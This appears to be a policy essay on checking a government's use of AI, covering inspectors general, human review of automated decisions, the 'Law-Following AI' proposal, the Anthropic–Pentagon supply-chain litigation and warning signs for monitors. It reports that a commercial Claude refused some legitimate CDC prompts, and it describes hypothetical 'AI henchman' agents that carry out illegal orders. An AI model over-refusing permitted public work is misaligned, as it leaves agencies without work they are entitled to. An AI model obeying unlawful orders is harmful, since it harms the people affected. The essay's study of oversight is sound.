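An inspector general for AI would have technical staff and clearance to examine classified systems. The office could read a system's logs, run test cases through it and report to Congress. Rozenshtein worries that agencies capture the inspectors who oversee them. A president can weaken oversight more quickly by dismissing inspectors general, as Trump did in 2025, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals makes it harder for Congress to protect a new one. An office under the comptroller general, who works for Congress, would be safer from dismissal. But it would have to ask the executive for records, and challenging a refusal in court could take years.

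Congress could also hire its own experts by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995, and by expanding the Congressional Research Service. Courts could train judges and appoint technical experts. These reforms are among the hardest to undo because a president can't easily interfere with experts who work for another branch. But expert advice helps only legislators and judges who want it, and a lack of technical advice was not why Hungary's governing party voted for the Fourth Amendment to the country's constitution.

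Lawmakers could require that a person make every important decision and that the agency be able to explain it, but an executive could undermine this rule while formally complying with it. An official who has to review 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and would probably have to give written reasons for rejecting a decision but not for approving it. Managers could also reassign anyone who overruled the software too often. Capping caseloads and publishing how often reviewers overrule the software would help. Because a rate near zero might only mean that the software is accurate, auditors would also have to insert some decisions they knew to be wrong and count how many the reviewers caught.

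### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building limits on the executive into the AI software it uses. Governments may one day let AI agents, which the paper defines as systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert, issue subpoenas, decide who receives benefits or give orders to police officers. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require these agents to obey a broad set of legal rules, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would serve its superior loyally but refuse an illegal order. Earlier legal scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each statute into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal text.

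They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". It would obey the law only when breaking it might get its superior into trouble. In their example, a prison warden takes offence at a prisoner's remark and forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's daily medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only persons, the medical staff were deceived, and the state in the example has immunity.

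The example slightly overstates the case for human officials. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that various immunities protect officials from lawsuits, especially at the federal level, and a president can pardon federal crimes. But human officials sometimes refuse orders for reasons other than fear of punishment, and an AI henchman would have no such reasons.

One proposed remedy is to bar AI agents from certain government roles unless they have been shown to follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that the check must cover cases where an agent's superiors tell it to break the law. Giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons has an analogue in Spanish law, according to Hernandez Delgado (2025) in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

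A requirement that the executive's AI agents follow the law would be hard to enforce. The executive buys the software and would normally test it too, so outsiders would need a right to run their own tests. Good results would show only how the agent behaved in those tests. Officials could also retrain an approved model, or use one that anybody can download and alter. Rozenshtein points out that nobody has settled how to teach a model what following the law means.

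That last difficulty gets much worse once a leader has captured the courts. Hungary's parliament followed the correct procedure when it passed the 2011 law on judges' retirement, and no court had ruled against the law when the first judges had to leave in June 2012, so a law-following AI agent in the justice ministry would have processed their departures. In Poland today, an agent told to carry out the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings would first have to decide which of two camps runs the Tribunal.

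Designers could tell AI agents to follow the highest court, but then whoever captures the court also gains control of the agents. They could tell agents to follow the government's own lawyers, but that would leave a president to interpret the limits on his own power. Or they could let agents rely on their own reading of the law, but then the company that trained them would be settling constitutional questions. Agents in EU countries could at least defer to the EU's Court of Justice on matters of EU law, while American agents would have no outside court to turn to.

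The most defensible rule is probably that AI agents refuse only orders no competent lawyer would defend, such as orders to forge a medical record, destroy ballots or defy a final judgment. This rule would have done little against Hungary's Fidesz party, which mostly changed the law before acting. It would matter more where leaders break existing rules, as Venezuela's did in the 2024 election.

Governments could also ban the use of AI agents in their own work. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position but doubt that a ban is wise, because it would prevent improvements to public services, foreign rivals would go ahead with AI anyway, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise AI that they don't trust. These are good reasons to let AI process forms, but they are weaker when the work is detaining people, because a slow process is part of what protects them.

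### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One attempt to limit a government's use of AI began with a supplier's contract and has been through two courts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, had sold its models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

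The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions.

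Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. That label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Defense One (Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

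Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no prior hearing, and had gone beyond a 2010 law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Technical evidence was important to the ruling. The Pentagon's four-page justification had suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the company showed that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once deployed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with real fear, since an under secretary had written to Anthropic on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

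The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, reasoning that the harm of having judges manage military procurement during a conflict outweighed the harm to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, had called the model a "fundamental black box", and Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's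 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

So unpredictability, which Lin treated as common to all such models, helped to justify excluding one company's models. The rulings do not formally contradict each other, because they rest on different statutes, and the government has argued that the California decision leaves the second designation intact (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

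### Whether a supplier can be a check

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious objection, because nobody voted for Anthropic, and a company that can forbid lawful uses under Trump could do the same to a president who was trying to repair institutions. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. No commander would accept that in combat, but Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

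The government also feared undisclosed guardrails that a company had built in. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests bad intent, but the episode shows that a model can obstruct legitimate public work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects when a vendor that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

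Anthropic gave two reasons for its limits, and they deserve different weight. The first was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and any manufacturer may warn a customer that a product is unsafe for some purpose. The second was that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but what to do about it is a political judgement that belongs to Congress.

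The company's best argument is that the punishment was unnecessary. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply have stopped buying (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its vendors, but the government went further and tried to cut the company off from every military contractor, even for work unrelated to defence. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic says the appeals ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk (CCIA's *D.C.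 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). Other suppliers may conclude that resisting the government is risky, much as Hungarian newspaper owners did when the government withdrew its advertising.

A supplier has a legitimate right to refuse a sale, especially if it states its limits in advance and the government can buy elsewhere. But the government's ability to buy elsewhere also makes refusal an unreliable check. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's restrictions were also only promises in a contract. It could not enforce them technically or see how the department was using the model. Its refusal did force the dispute into public view, which a quiet change of contract terms would not have done.

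Congress could largely remove the question of the supplier's legitimacy by writing the two restrictions into a statute. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude the restricted uses, whichever company held it. A president could still have his lawyers read the statute narrowly, but he could not avoid it by changing vendors.

### Warning signs

Monitoring could help where these limits fail or nobody adopts them. The general warning signs of backsliding are mostly changes in law, but an executive can introduce AI through a purchase or an internal instruction, so monitors have to read purchasing records and internal directives.

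| Warning sign | Earlier step it resembles | Where it could appear in the United States | Can outsiders track it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies merge personal databases | Venezuela's Maisanta program | Privacy notices, data-sharing agreements, contracts | Largely, outside national security |
| Software screens officials for loyalty | Purges of judges and civil servants | AI inventories, staff complaints, lawsuits | Poorly |
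| Systems become exempt from audit or records law | Limits on what Hungary's Constitutional Court could review | Statutes, executive orders, refused records requests | Yes, if the exemption is public |
| Agencies remove human reviewers | Replacement of people who might refuse | Regulations, staffing figures, rates of overruling | Partly |
| Agencies deny access to overseers | Dismissal of inspectors general | Audit reports, committee letters, court filings | Yes, while the overseers still function |

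Merged databases can catch benefit fraud, and software may do routine checks better than a tired clerk. A monitor can usefully ask who may search the combined records and for what purpose. The US Privacy Act requires agencies to publish a notice when they create or change a system of personal records, so the monitor can compare the old and new lists of permitted uses. The notices don't record what officials actually search for.

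Loyalty screening is the hardest sign to detect and perhaps the most serious. Rozenshtein notes that the government manages federal email centrally and that employees have few privacy rights in their work messages. An agency could therefore screen staff without new equipment or a new law. An inventory might list the tool as one for summarizing messages. The first solid evidence would probably come from an employee or from a pattern in who lost promotions. Economists could test for such a pattern, as they did with Maisanta.

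Individual entries in the yearly inventories of federal AI are more useful than the totals, which changes in reporting can inflate. A monitor could track each law enforcement tool from year to year and ask why any disappeared or had their descriptions changed. A gap in the Justice Department's list may be legitimate, but a committee with clearance could ask to see what is missing.

Congress's access to information about automated systems is the quickest sign to check. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can request the instructions that officials give these systems, the systems' error rates and how many of their decisions people reversed. Agencies will have to answer or decline, and either response can be public within weeks, long before it could affect an annual democracy index.
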